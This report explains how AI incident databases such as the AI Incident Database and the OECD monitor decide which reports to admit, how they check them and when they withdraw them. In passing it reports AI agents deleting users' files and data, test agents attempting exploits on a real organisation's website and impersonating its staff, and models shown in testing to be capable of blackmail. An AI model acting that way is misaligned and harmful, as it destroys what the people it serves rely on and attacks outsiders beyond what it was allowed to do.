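# How AI incident reporting systems admit, check and withdraw reports

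## What an incident report is, and the three decisions every database makes

AI incident reporting systems collect accounts of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. Some are public databases that volunteers and researchers fill, mostly from news articles. Others are legal channels through which companies must notify a government agency. Their operators want to prevent repeat failures or hold someone responsible for them, but seldom manage both. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and attributed this difficulty to incentives, because a company that expects a fine has good reason not to volunteer what went wrong.

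Researchers often draw on three public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from anyone, and human editors review them. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also accepts public submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which takes in clusters of news articles and uses language models to sort them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled all three, merged the overlapping records and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

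### Events, reports and records

People use "incident" for the thing that happened, the article about it and the database entry, so each needs its own name. An event is something that happened, or that somebody claims happened. A report is one source's account of the event, such as a news article, a company filing or a user's complaint. An incident record is the database's entry for the event, and it may draw on many reports. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors add a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response about the same event to the existing record instead of opening a new one.

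SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* look like two reports of one event, since both give the same number of files. The first headline presents the deletion as fact and names a technical cause, while the second includes the word "allegedly". An editor who filed them separately would count the incident twice and record what seems to be a single claim with two different levels of certainty.

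Counts of reports and counts of incidents therefore differ a good deal. The AIID held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). At about the same time, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the database. For self-driving cars alone, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 565 reports of 75 incidents.

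Deciding where one event ends and another begins can require judgement. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and each family could count as a separate incident. The OECD monitor groups articles automatically within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article that appears later can end up as a separate incident, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. This leaves a duplicate in the data. Wrongly merging two events is probably worse for anyone studying failures, because one of them disappears.

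### Admission, verification and withdrawal

The people who run an incident database must decide how to handle admission, verification and withdrawal. The admission rule is the test a report must pass to be included. Verification means checking whether the event happened as reported and whether AI contributed to it. Withdrawal means marking or removing a record once its central claim no longer stands.

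Suppose an employee of a small logistics firm posts online that a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software commands by itself, has deleted the firm's customer database. The firm makes no comment. A reader submits the post to an incident database.

If the admission rule allows allegations, an editor opens a record, puts "allegedly" in the title and names the company that built the agent. If the rule requires confirmation, the editor holds the post in a queue or rejects it, and a researcher who searches for deletions by coding agents won't find it. If the system is a legal one that takes reports only from AI developers, the employee's post doesn't count as a report, however good its evidence.

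Verification then means checking both that the data is gone and that the agent removed it. Screenshots from the employee might show that the data is gone, but they are much weaker evidence that the agent removed it, because that depends on logs held by the firm and the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on how to investigate such cases, describes public databases as holding only what somebody has published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect full data on their own systems. An editor can ask for the logs, though not if the post was anonymous. Wei and Heim note that anonymity can make follow-up impossible, but also that fear of reprisal is a main reason why individuals stay silent, so a ban on anonymous reports could discourage people from reporting.

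Three weeks later the firm hands its logs to a journalist. The data did vanish while the agent was running, but a clean-up script scheduled by an employee months earlier had deleted it. The record's evidence status now has to change from "alleged", because the claim that made it an AI incident is false.

What happens next depends on the withdrawal policy. If the editor deletes the record, anyone who cited it finds a dead link and cannot tell whether the claim was wrong or the company's lawyers pressed for its removal. If the editor leaves the record unchanged, later studies keep counting it. A withdrawal notice under the old identifier lets researchers drop the case from their counts and lets everyone else see why it was withdrawn. Filing the journalist's article as a new incident would be the worst outcome, because the correction would then add one to the total. Atherton and McGregor warn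 editors against this mistake.

A report can be corrected without being withdrawn. Suppose the logs had shown that the agent did issue the delete command, but that the firm restored everything from a backup within the hour. The report's central claim would still be true, and only its account of the severity of the harm would need to change.

### Allegations, near misses, hazards and demonstrations

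People dismiss four quite different things as "unverified" or "hypothetical".

An unconfirmed allegation is a claim about an event that nobody has yet fully checked. One example is the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, where the word "reportedly" marks the doubt. More evidence could confirm or refute the claim.

A near miss is a real event that could readily have caused harm but did not. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. A near miss can be as well documented as a fatal crash. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

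A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could plausibly lead to harm, but no event has occurred yet. The AIID calls a similar category an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) traces that category to the AIID's review queue, which two years after the database's launch had filled with reports that failed the test for an incident but seemed worth keeping.

A demonstration is a failure that researchers or testers produce on purpose, with no harm to an outside party. The failure is real, and often better recorded than any accident, but it happened in a test. Demonstrations easily end up in lists of harm. Wei and Heim open with a list of "high-profile cases of harm" that includes a $25.6 million scam and an AI that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, but also models that testers had shown to be capable of blackmail. When Mengesha and colleagues searched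 the AIID for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, three of the twelve full matches were safety tests.

"Unconfirmed" describes the evidence and the other three terms describe what happened, so they can be combined, as in an alleged near miss or a well-confirmed hazard. The distinction matters in practice because near misses are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm, so an operator who discards every report without an injury would lose most of them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigation of near misses and that the Basel II banking framework uses them as an input to risk management.

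*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the point where a near miss begins as an open question for AI. Even a single agency can use two different thresholds. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented two working definitions at NIST, the US standards agency. The one for attacks on AI systems covers an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" a system, and the one for misuse and malfunction requires that harm occurred.

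### The two errors and who pays for them

A database can admit a false report, or it can lose a true one. Different people pay.

A false report first harms the company it names, which suffers damage to its reputation and has to spend time rebutting the claim. Researchers who count the reports in the database get wrong results. The public may worry about the wrong thing, and editors may become more skeptical of people with genuine complaints. The damage can spread quickly because outsiders treat these databases as authorities. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AIID published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study". Nobody had filed a false report in that case, but one could have spread the same way.

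When a true report is lost, the victim loses a public record that might have supported a complaint or helped others in the same position find each other. Researchers miss a signal, which is a pattern that suggests an unrecognised risk, and the public suffers when the failure happens again. The company responsible often benefits. A false record is more likely to be challenged than a missing one, because the party it injures has a motive to complain, whereas usually nobody knows to ask for a missing record.

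A database that admitted only incidents confirmed by the companies involved would clearly delay or lose many reports. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them there. The true share of confirmed incidents is higher, because companies also confirm them in press statements and in court. Strict confirmation would probably affect reports of unfamiliar harms most, because the first reports of such harms sound least believable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts the discovery of these harms among the main benefits of reporting, since regulators need not specify in advance what they are looking for.

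A very loose rule also has risks. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold can be so low that reports of doubtful value swamp the system, and readers can then miss true reports. Vague rules can let companies avoid reporting. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then did not disclose thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

### Six filters between an event and a database

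Most true reports vanish long before an editor sees them. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters in sequence. Take the version of the invented case in which the agent really did delete the customer data:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody can notice it. A clerk finds the customer table empty.
2. Attribution: people recognise the harm as an AI failure. The manager suspects the agent and does not blame a colleague.
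3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and it survives. The agent has not wiped its own logs along with the data.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it. The employee decides that posting is worth the risk to the job.
5. Capture: the database picks the report up. A contributor happens to read the post and submits it.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

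Before a report is admitted, database policy governs only capture and scope. A law can act earlier, by making disclosure compulsory or requiring companies to keep logs. Verification and withdrawal, though much debated, apply only to reports that have already been admitted.

The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six filters let through half the cases that reached it, so that one event in 64 entered the database. An editor who captured every report and rejected none would raise that to one in 16, but the database would still miss the other 15.

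The filters let some incidents through far more easily than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States to get through easily. They expect the opposite for a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, where no claimant can afford a court case and no journalist writes about it. Detection is patchy even inside companies with good monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The AIID relies on a small group of contributors: 123 named people made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of them send in whatever they come across in their ordinary reading.

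### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database is roughly a product of three quantities:

incidents recorded = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events that reach the database

The count includes only the share of incidents that passes all six filters. If it doubles, people may be using AI twice as much, each use may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may have become twice as interested. The count alone doesn't show which. To get a rate, one must divide the count by the amount of use or exposure, and also know how the share of incidents reported has changed. Aviation has had such figures for decades. The AI Incident Database presents aviation as a model, with deaths per passenger mile down 81-fold since 1970.

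Mengesha and colleagues worked through a case for chatbots. They asked how often, when US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. Matching AIID records rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The number of harmful conversations those records described rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries that summed up many cases at once. From usage data they then estimated the real totals:

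| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by about two thirds, but harm per conversation fell by nearly half. Someone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous to use.

The estimate is less certain than it looks in the table. The number of harmful responses is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of undesired answers, which comes from figures OpenAI published about its own models. The falling rate in effect applies OpenAI's own assessment of ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the calculation gave 58.6% weight to the interpretation that use was rising while harm per use fell, and 31.6% to no classification.

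Good denominators for incident rates are rare. California requires companies to report the miles their test vehicles drive autonomously, so Abraham and colleagues had a solid denominator for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, they had to use the number of stars that users had given to eight open-source software projects. Reports of the self-driving incidents also came an average of 170 days after the events, and such delays tend to make the latest months in a database look safer than they were.

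A database's own rules also affect its incident count. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a steady bias cancels out when comparing two periods, but this holds only if the method of measurement stays the same. If an editor starts admitting unconfirmed allegations in March, recorded incidents will rise in April even if nothing in the world has changed. Unless the database publishes the date of the new rule, an outside researcher has little chance of spotting the cause.

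## The AI Incident Database: recording allegations without ruling on them

In *Defining an “AI Incident”*, the AI Incident Database's operators call their criteria adaptive and point readers to a growing set of rules for editors. Atherton and McGregor issued Version 2 of those rules on 1 October 2026. Its governing principle is that the database "records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". An editor who opens a record is vouching that somebody has publicly made a claim that meets the criteria, and readers have to judge whether the claim is true.

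### How hazards got into the database

The first collection consisted almost entirely of harmful incidents. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, started from links others had assembled, drew search terms from them and read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yoon left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that described no real harm. The operators warned that the collection represented only "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough to reach the popular or research press.

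By late 2022 the database held more than 300 incidents, and its review queue had a backlog of reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, by Sean McGregor, Kevin Paeth and Khoa Lam, responded to the backlog by proposing a second category, the issue. An incident remained an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated, while an issue was an alleged harm that had not yet happened or been noticed. The idea came partly from CVE, the catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose users treat a flaw in a web server's code separately from a leak of the data on it, because people should be able to fix the flaw without waiting for a leak.

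The hardest example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about its use on Palestinians, but none described a known misidentification, so editors had no event to record. They could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy and to freedom from discrimination, but the checkpoint's human operators might impose the same harm without any AI, and the case would then fail the causation test. With an issue tier, editors could keep the reports without deciding whether the system's existence was a harm or whether AI caused it.

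McGregor, Paeth and Lam also expected the tier to encourage disclosure. If a country penalised companies for failing to report incidents, it could waive the penalty for a company that reported first and argued about the classification later. They were predicting the effect of laws that did not yet exist, and they offered no evidence from AI companies.

A blog post that accompanied *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* sorted three headlines. A Chinese AI "prosecutor" was not an incident because the harm had not happened yet. An article on deepfakes in online relationships lacked a specific example. Altered street signs that fool image classifiers were a vulnerability that nobody had exploited. According to the post, most decisions depend on whether someone is alleging that the stricter criteria are met. The boundary therefore depends partly on who complains. A harm alleged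 by a lawyer or a journalist becomes an incident, while an identical harm that nobody has alleged may stay an issue or never enter the database.

The issue tier has stayed small. A database search described in the eDiscovery Today blog post *The AI Incident Database* (2026) returned 6,330 results, of which 403 (about 6%) were issue reports.

The 2022 proposal also introduced the variant, for systems that fail repeatedly in the same way. If a facial recognition system misidentified hundreds of people, editors could not write a record for each case, so they would write one and group the rest under it as variants. Each variant would have its own number after a decimal point, so the second variant of Incident 30 would be AIID:30.2. A variant originally had to share the "same causative factors" as the first case. Atherton and McGregor now ask that a variant involve the same system and have "substantially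 similar" causes and harms.

Variants are also an exception to the sourcing rule. According to a notice on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* page, a variant does not need to have appeared anywhere outside the database. Someone who has seen a known failure repeat can report it directly, without citing an article or court filing. This is a sensible way to collect repeated failures, but it fits poorly with a principle that limits the database to publicly documented allegations.

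### The five-question test

Under Version 2, an editor asks five questions of each submission:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI system help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential event, and can the editor express any doubt without speculating?

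For the third question, editors use a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The AI need not be the main cause. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposed employee data through ordinary access controls. The case is out of scope because AI was the purpose of the programme but had no part in the leak. A chatbot outage usually fails the fourth question, even if thousands of users report it, but it would pass if it interrupted emergency care.

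The fifth question requires only one source, so the editor doesn't need a second witness, logs or confirmation from the company. The logistics employee's post about a deleted customer database, from the invented case earlier, would probably be admitted. It describes an event, an agent and a loss, and editors may rely on a firsthand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. A saved copy of an uncorroborated post could therefore support a record.

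A low bar for admission lets the database include evidence that a stricter editor would exclude, especially from places with few journalists. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton describes noticing reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, then working backward through local coverage that foreign outlets had largely ignored. At least 15 of the 148 records added between May and July 2026 came from that search. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters of records as a measure of how often harm occurs.

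### Near harm and blocked attacks

The database records a near-harm event as an incident, just as it does actual harm, but only if whatever prevented the harm was independent of the AI system. A bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice meets that condition, while a built-in safeguard usually does not.

The rule keeps out the many cases in which safety features worked, but it also removes evidence of how often those features are needed. If a robot's emergency stop prevented 99 collisions with workers and failed on the hundredth, the database would probably contain one incident. A researcher would see no sign of the 99 earlier occasions when only the emergency stop prevented a collision.

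For cases further from harm, the guide gives these defaults:

| Case | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| A paper shows that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack | Issue |
| Researchers generate a deceptive image in a laboratory demonstration | Usually an issue |
| A model fails a benchmark, or invents facts in a test, with no consequences outside it | Excluded, unless a concrete event qualifies |
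| A security researcher demonstrates an exploit with no harm or near harm to outsiders | Excluded, unless a concrete event qualifies |
| An attacker tries an exploit on a real target, harm is credible, and an outside intervention, a failed step or an independent circumstance prevents it | Near harm, so an incident |

The rules for demonstrations are inconsistent. A paper on a theoretical attack becomes an issue, but a working demonstration of an attack, which is usually better evidence, is on the list of exclusions. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who can find no qualifying event to classify the material as an issue "or leave it outside current scope", without saying how to choose. They are also undecided about a false citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft, which is normally "a product error or issue". One careful editor could therefore keep a red-team study (a deliberate attempt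 to make a system misbehave) as a hazard while another discards the same study.

The rule on blocked exploits is broader than the general rule on near harm because it also covers an attack that fails through a mistake in one of its own steps. It still excludes ordinary probes. A real target must have come close to being harmed, which can happen by accident during a test. In November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database carried Incident 1828, in which AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. The agents were taking part in evaluations, but Epoch AI was a real outside party that had not approved the first of the three events or received notice of it.

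### Sources and wording

Editors build each record on a baseline report. They prefer a public primary document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company disclosure. Their next choice is an independent report with clear sourcing, followed by specialised or local sources with unique facts, and finally firsthand social media posts. When two reports are equally good, editors prefer the earliest one that is free to read.

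This ranking measures closeness to the event more than reliability. A complaint in a lawsuit is a court filing, but one side wrote it. Atherton and McGregor note that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did while remaining "self-protective about responsibility", and they recommend combining such documents with journalism. Most of the checks they require compare the record with its source. For example, the editor confirms that the source attributes an image to AI, but nobody has to establish independently that the image came from an AI system. The editor also checks the finished title against the baseline report.

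Editors use wording to show how far a claim has been established. They write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit. When a company admits an event but not wider wrongdoing, they state the event plainly and hedge only the disputed cause or harm. When a court or regulator finds a violation, they state the finding and name the body where that helps. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, they still call it "alleged". If people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, they say whose judgement they are reporting.

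The hedges do little to separate strong claims from weak ones. Among the first 122 titles in Atherton's list for May to July 2026, 116 include "reportedly", "allegedly", "purportedly" or a close relative. A sanction is a formal act of a court, yet one title describes four lawyers as "Reportedly Sanctioned" over false citations, while another uses no hedge for a lawyer sanctioned for the same kind of error. The wording can also differ between publications. Atherton's August list has the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell "Reportedly" filing a bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors, but the October guide gives a title for the same event with no hedge. Atherton warns that editors may revise titles later.

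The editors' form labels the fields for the developer, the deployer and the harmed party "alleged", even where the company has admitted everything. A separate field for evidence status would solve much of this problem, but the form has none. The result can be confusing, as in Incident 30. Its title is the unhedged "Poor Performance of Tesla Factory Robots", but a line below begins "Alleged:" and names Tesla as developer, deployer and victim. An analyst who classified the case wrote that the delay and losses could not be linked to the robots and were due to management misallocating resources. Yet the attached articles include Elon Musk's admission that "excessive automation" was a mistake. A researcher who wants to know whether AI caused the losses has to read the reports and decide.

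### When later reporting reverses a story

Section 9.3 of the guide covers later reporting that undermines a record's core premise. Atherton and McGregor's examples are a forged forensic report and a disputed finding that a video was a deepfake. Editors should pause ingestion or revise the record to show the uncertainty. They should not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If they can no longer support the claim of AI involvement, the record "may need to be reclassified or removed from the incident collection".

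Pausing helps only if the doubt arises before the record is complete. Revision suits an unresolved dispute, since the editor can restore the stronger wording if the original claim holds up. Reclassifying a disproved claim as an issue is harder, because an issue is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. In the logistics case, once the investigation had established from the logs that a scheduled script deleted the data, removal would be the natural choice, unless the investigation had also uncovered a real weakness in the agent.

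The guide sets no standard of proof or deadline for removing a record, and does not specify who decides. Its sentence on removal mentions only doubtful AI involvement, so editors have to infer from the five-question test what to do about an event that never happened. Most importantly for later researchers, the guide does not require a public notice when a record is removed.

Editors should correct errors transparently and leave a note when they change the boundary of an incident. But a note about a later correction or reversal is optional, and a note attached to a record is of little use once the record has been removed. When editors merge duplicate entries, the retired identifier redirects to the surviving one, so old citations still work. A redirect could also lead to a withdrawal notice, but the guide doesn't provide for this.

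The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists a public view of flagged reports that may have problems and another of submissions under review, but no register of withdrawn records. Incident pages have a "View History" tool, but it helps only while the page exists. A missing incident number could be indirect evidence of a removal. The 148 records that Atherton listed in August 2026 filled every number from 1471 to 1618. If one later disappeared, a researcher could find the gap by comparing two of the database's downloadable snapshots, but the comparison would not show whether the story was false, the editors had changed their criteria or somebody had complained.

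### Uncertainty that no rule removes

Paeth and colleagues argue that companies' own reports would not make this hedging unnecessary. They reviewed more than 750 incidents in the database, looking for cases that were hard to handle with its editing methods. They found events with unclear dates, failures that repeat many times, and harms with no identifiable victim. In one record, YouTube allegedly recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to the users who were already most sceptical of the result. Even if the effect on public debate was serious, it is unclear whether any individual user was harmed.

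Paeth and colleagues' most general finding concerns facts that editors cannot establish. Some are unavailable to the public because only the developer has the logs, and a law could compel disclosure. Others are unattainable, for example if the logs never recorded the relevant step, somebody destroyed them, or a customer altered the system in ways its developer never saw. Causation is also a problem because it depends on what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a mandatory reporting system will have missing information, and that this is no reason to stop collecting reports, since aviation and cybersecurity have long managed with similar uncertainty.

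This is a good argument against demanding proof before admitting a report, but it is less useful for judging how reliable the admitted records are. The study uses difficult examples chosen by people who run or contribute to the database, and it contains no estimate of how many records later proved false.

It also supports labelling uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues concede that the core editing method did not do this explicitly, but they point to the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, an optional scheme for classifying the technical causes of incidents, as a partial remedy. Its analysts mark each annotation as "known" or "potential" and store the passage and reasoning behind it, so that others can upgrade or downgrade it later. At the time of the study, they had covered 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. Version 2 of the guide, published two years after the study, does not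 extend these labels to every record.

### Is it fair to publish unproved allegations?

A company can reasonably complain that the database lends authority to accusations nobody has proved. A hedge in an incident's title helps the company only with people who read the title. The site also counts incidents for each company, and an allegation adds as much to that count as a court finding. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a high count does not measure culpability, but people who get the data elsewhere may never see the warning. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models classify the database's reports for policymakers and researchers. The initiative does caution its users that the reports vary in quality and reliability.

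The best argument for recording unproven allegations is that they are already public and would remain so if the database rejected them. Recording them lets editors attach the company's denial and any later finding. Admitting only proven cases would also favour companies that can afford to settle, because a settlement without an admission produces no finding and would therefore keep the incident out of the database.

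Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are the clearest case for early publication. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, acknowledged that in such records "causality is not always established", but argued that they still show how chatbots can become part of a crisis. Families had produced chat logs, which other developers could learn from during the years courts might take to decide what role the chatbot had played.

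Editors can also limit the damage by naming only what the evidence supports. They are not allowed to guess the developer from its market share or the style of a text, and they can leave the developer field empty. Epoch AI took the same approach when it publicly described how agents had attacked its website. It named no model or developer because it had not verified which ones were involved.

The AI Incident Database's editorial workflow and final checklist do not include asking the named company for comment. The database has accepted incident responses since December 2022, but its guide defines a response as a concrete action, such as an investigation or a refund. A bare denial does not qualify, though an editor could attach it as an additional report if it offered a substantially different perspective.

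Private individuals have a stronger complaint than companies. The guide has detailed rules for protecting victims' names but covers the names of people accused of causing harm in much less detail. Two titles from mid-2026 give the full names of men accused of publishing deepfake pornography. If a court acquitted one of them, editors would have good reason to revise or remove the record, but they would not have to publish a notice. Without one, anyone with an older copy of the database would still have the accusation under his name and would find no correction at the old identifier.

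## Two registries built from public sources: the OECD monitor and the Agent Incident Registry

Human editors decide what enters the AI Incident Database. The OECD instead uses language models to select entries for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from the world's news every day. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, the monitor began in 2023. Its live site, the OECD's *AIM*, is still labelled "Beta". On 12 November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of incidents the AI Incident Database had recorded by then.

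The Agent Incident Registry is far smaller and stricter than the OECD monitor. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe 487 records about AI agents, each with a source that a curator could retrieve and a sentence quoted from that source.

### What the OECD counts

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be:

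- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD uses "AI hazard" for a situation in which an AI system could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

The AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident. The OECD's definitions class it as a hazard because no harm followed, and the same label covers forecasts and policy disputes. The hazards dated 10 November 2026 included a prediction by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data-centre components. A researcher looking for near misses would have to separate them from entries like these.

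### From news cluster to record

The process starts with Event Registry, a news-tracking platform that handles more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. The OECD takes the clusters tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screens a summary of each cluster and removes those that seem to involve no incident or hazard. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

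Because a cluster's summary can mislead, the models also classify each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event with three articles as an incident. If they then classify two of the articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If they find no incident or hazard in any of the three, the event becomes "unrelated" and doesn't enter the monitor.

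Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker. A local newspaper interviews the worker and reports the injury, while two national sites carry an earlier agency story that mentions only a dangerous malfunction. The vote is two to one for "hazard", so the label does not show the injury, even though the local newspaper had the best evidence.

Each article counts as one vote, even if it is a copy of another. The OECD's record *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025) covers "Margaux Blanchard", a fictitious freelance writer whose work appeared in Wired and Business Insider. It has 21 articles, three of which share a headline, on the sites of the Guardian, Yahoo and AOL. The repetition didn't change the result because the models labelled 20 of the 21 articles as incidents, but it could have decided the result in a cluster of only three articles.

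Another model, o3-mini, writes the record's title, summary and details such as harm type and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. Finally, to find duplicates, software compares the new summary with existing ones by cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are once a model has turned them into lists of numbers. Then o3-mini checks whether any of the ten closest matches belongs with the new event.

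None of these steps tests whether the news is true. The OECD says it "does not independently verify" information from third parties, and that including an article is not an endorsement. It relies on reputable outlets. But a model can drop the doubts those outlets express when it condenses their articles. Three headlines in the Blanchard record included "apparently", "seemingly" or "allegedly", but the record's title has no such word.

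### Where the labels go wrong

In October 2026 the OECD's *AIM* included a record titled "AI-Driven Cyberattacks Expose Millions of Personal Data in Japan". According to its summary, experts only suspected that AI had been used. The model classified the attacks as an incident, partly because of the AI system's "plausible involvement", even though its explanation described AI use as "not definitively confirmed". This misapplies the OECD's definitions, which use "plausibly" for harm that has not happened yet. In Japan the harm was certain and the role of AI was in doubt. The AI Incident Database's editors would have written "allegedly", but the OECD has no category for harm that AI is only suspected of causing.

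The merging step can also hide an event. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, acknowledged that its AI agents had browsed the web in ways it did not intend while evaluating other companies' models. On the same day, G7 finance ministers agreed to rehearse their response to AI-driven cyberattacks. The monitor has one record that combines the two stories and another for the G7 exercise alone. The explanation for the combined record covers only the exercise, with the conclusion that "no incident has happened yet". A search for incidents would therefore miss what Tencent's agents did, and a count of hazards would include the exercise twice.

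Some records do not describe a single event. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Target Majority of Organizations, Study Finds* (2026) records a survey by Bitdefender, a company that sells security software. The survey found that 59% of organisations had experienced AI-assisted social engineering (attacks that trick people) in the past year. The result may be right, but the record covers an unknown number of attacks and counts as one entry, as does a record of a single deleted file.

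The monitor is more useful for finding cases than for judging them. Its entries from two days in November include a Bulgarian official's warning about automated reviews of disability decisions, a scam in the Turkish city of Kocaeli and a leak of 189 people's photographs in South Korea. English-speaking contributors to a volunteer database could easily have missed all three. Someone who reads the articles behind each entry can learn a lot from the monitor.

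### A method that has changed without a new version

On 2 December 2026, the OECD's published description of its method was the same as in September 2025 and named the same three OpenAI models. The monitor itself seems to have changed since then. The description lists three categories, but the models' explanations also refer to "Complementary Information", which covers updates and responses to earlier events, and to "Beneficial Use". The phrase "Beneficial Use" appears in several explanations for events of 9 and 10 November 2026, but in none of those for 16 events from mid-October.

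If the OECD added that category between those dates, some events that would have counted as hazards in October may not have counted in November, and researchers would have no dated notice of the change. The OECD had also changed its classification method earlier. Before November 2024 it classified news with traditional machine learning, and it is still relabelling those entries.

Even the monitor's growth rate is unclear. The OECD's description gives two figures for new incidents and hazards, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. The totals on the live site rose by about 500 between 17 October and 12 November, or roughly 19 a day.

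For this reason, the OECD's own statements about trends need careful reading. Its *AI Incidents* page refers to an exponential increase in incidents, while the live monitor's front page says they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news has grown faster than incidents. Dividing by the amount of AI news helps correct for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it doesn't give a rate of harm per use. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD working paper, is suitably cautious, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the coverage.

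### What happens to a correction in week two

The OECD adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears, because media coverage peaks then. Corrections often take longer.

The invented logistics firm is again the example. On a Monday, eight outlets report that a coding agent has deleted the firm's customer data. The models label the event an incident, and the summary gives the agent as the cause. Ten days later, a journalist who has seen the logs reports that an old clean-up script deleted the data.

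The models might classify the new article as unrelated to AI harm and discard it. The original record would then stay in the monitor with no sign of the correction.

They might instead classify the article as an incident because it retells the story of an AI agent deleting data. The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The correction would then add one to the number of AI incidents, a mistake the AI Incident Database warns against in its guide for editors.

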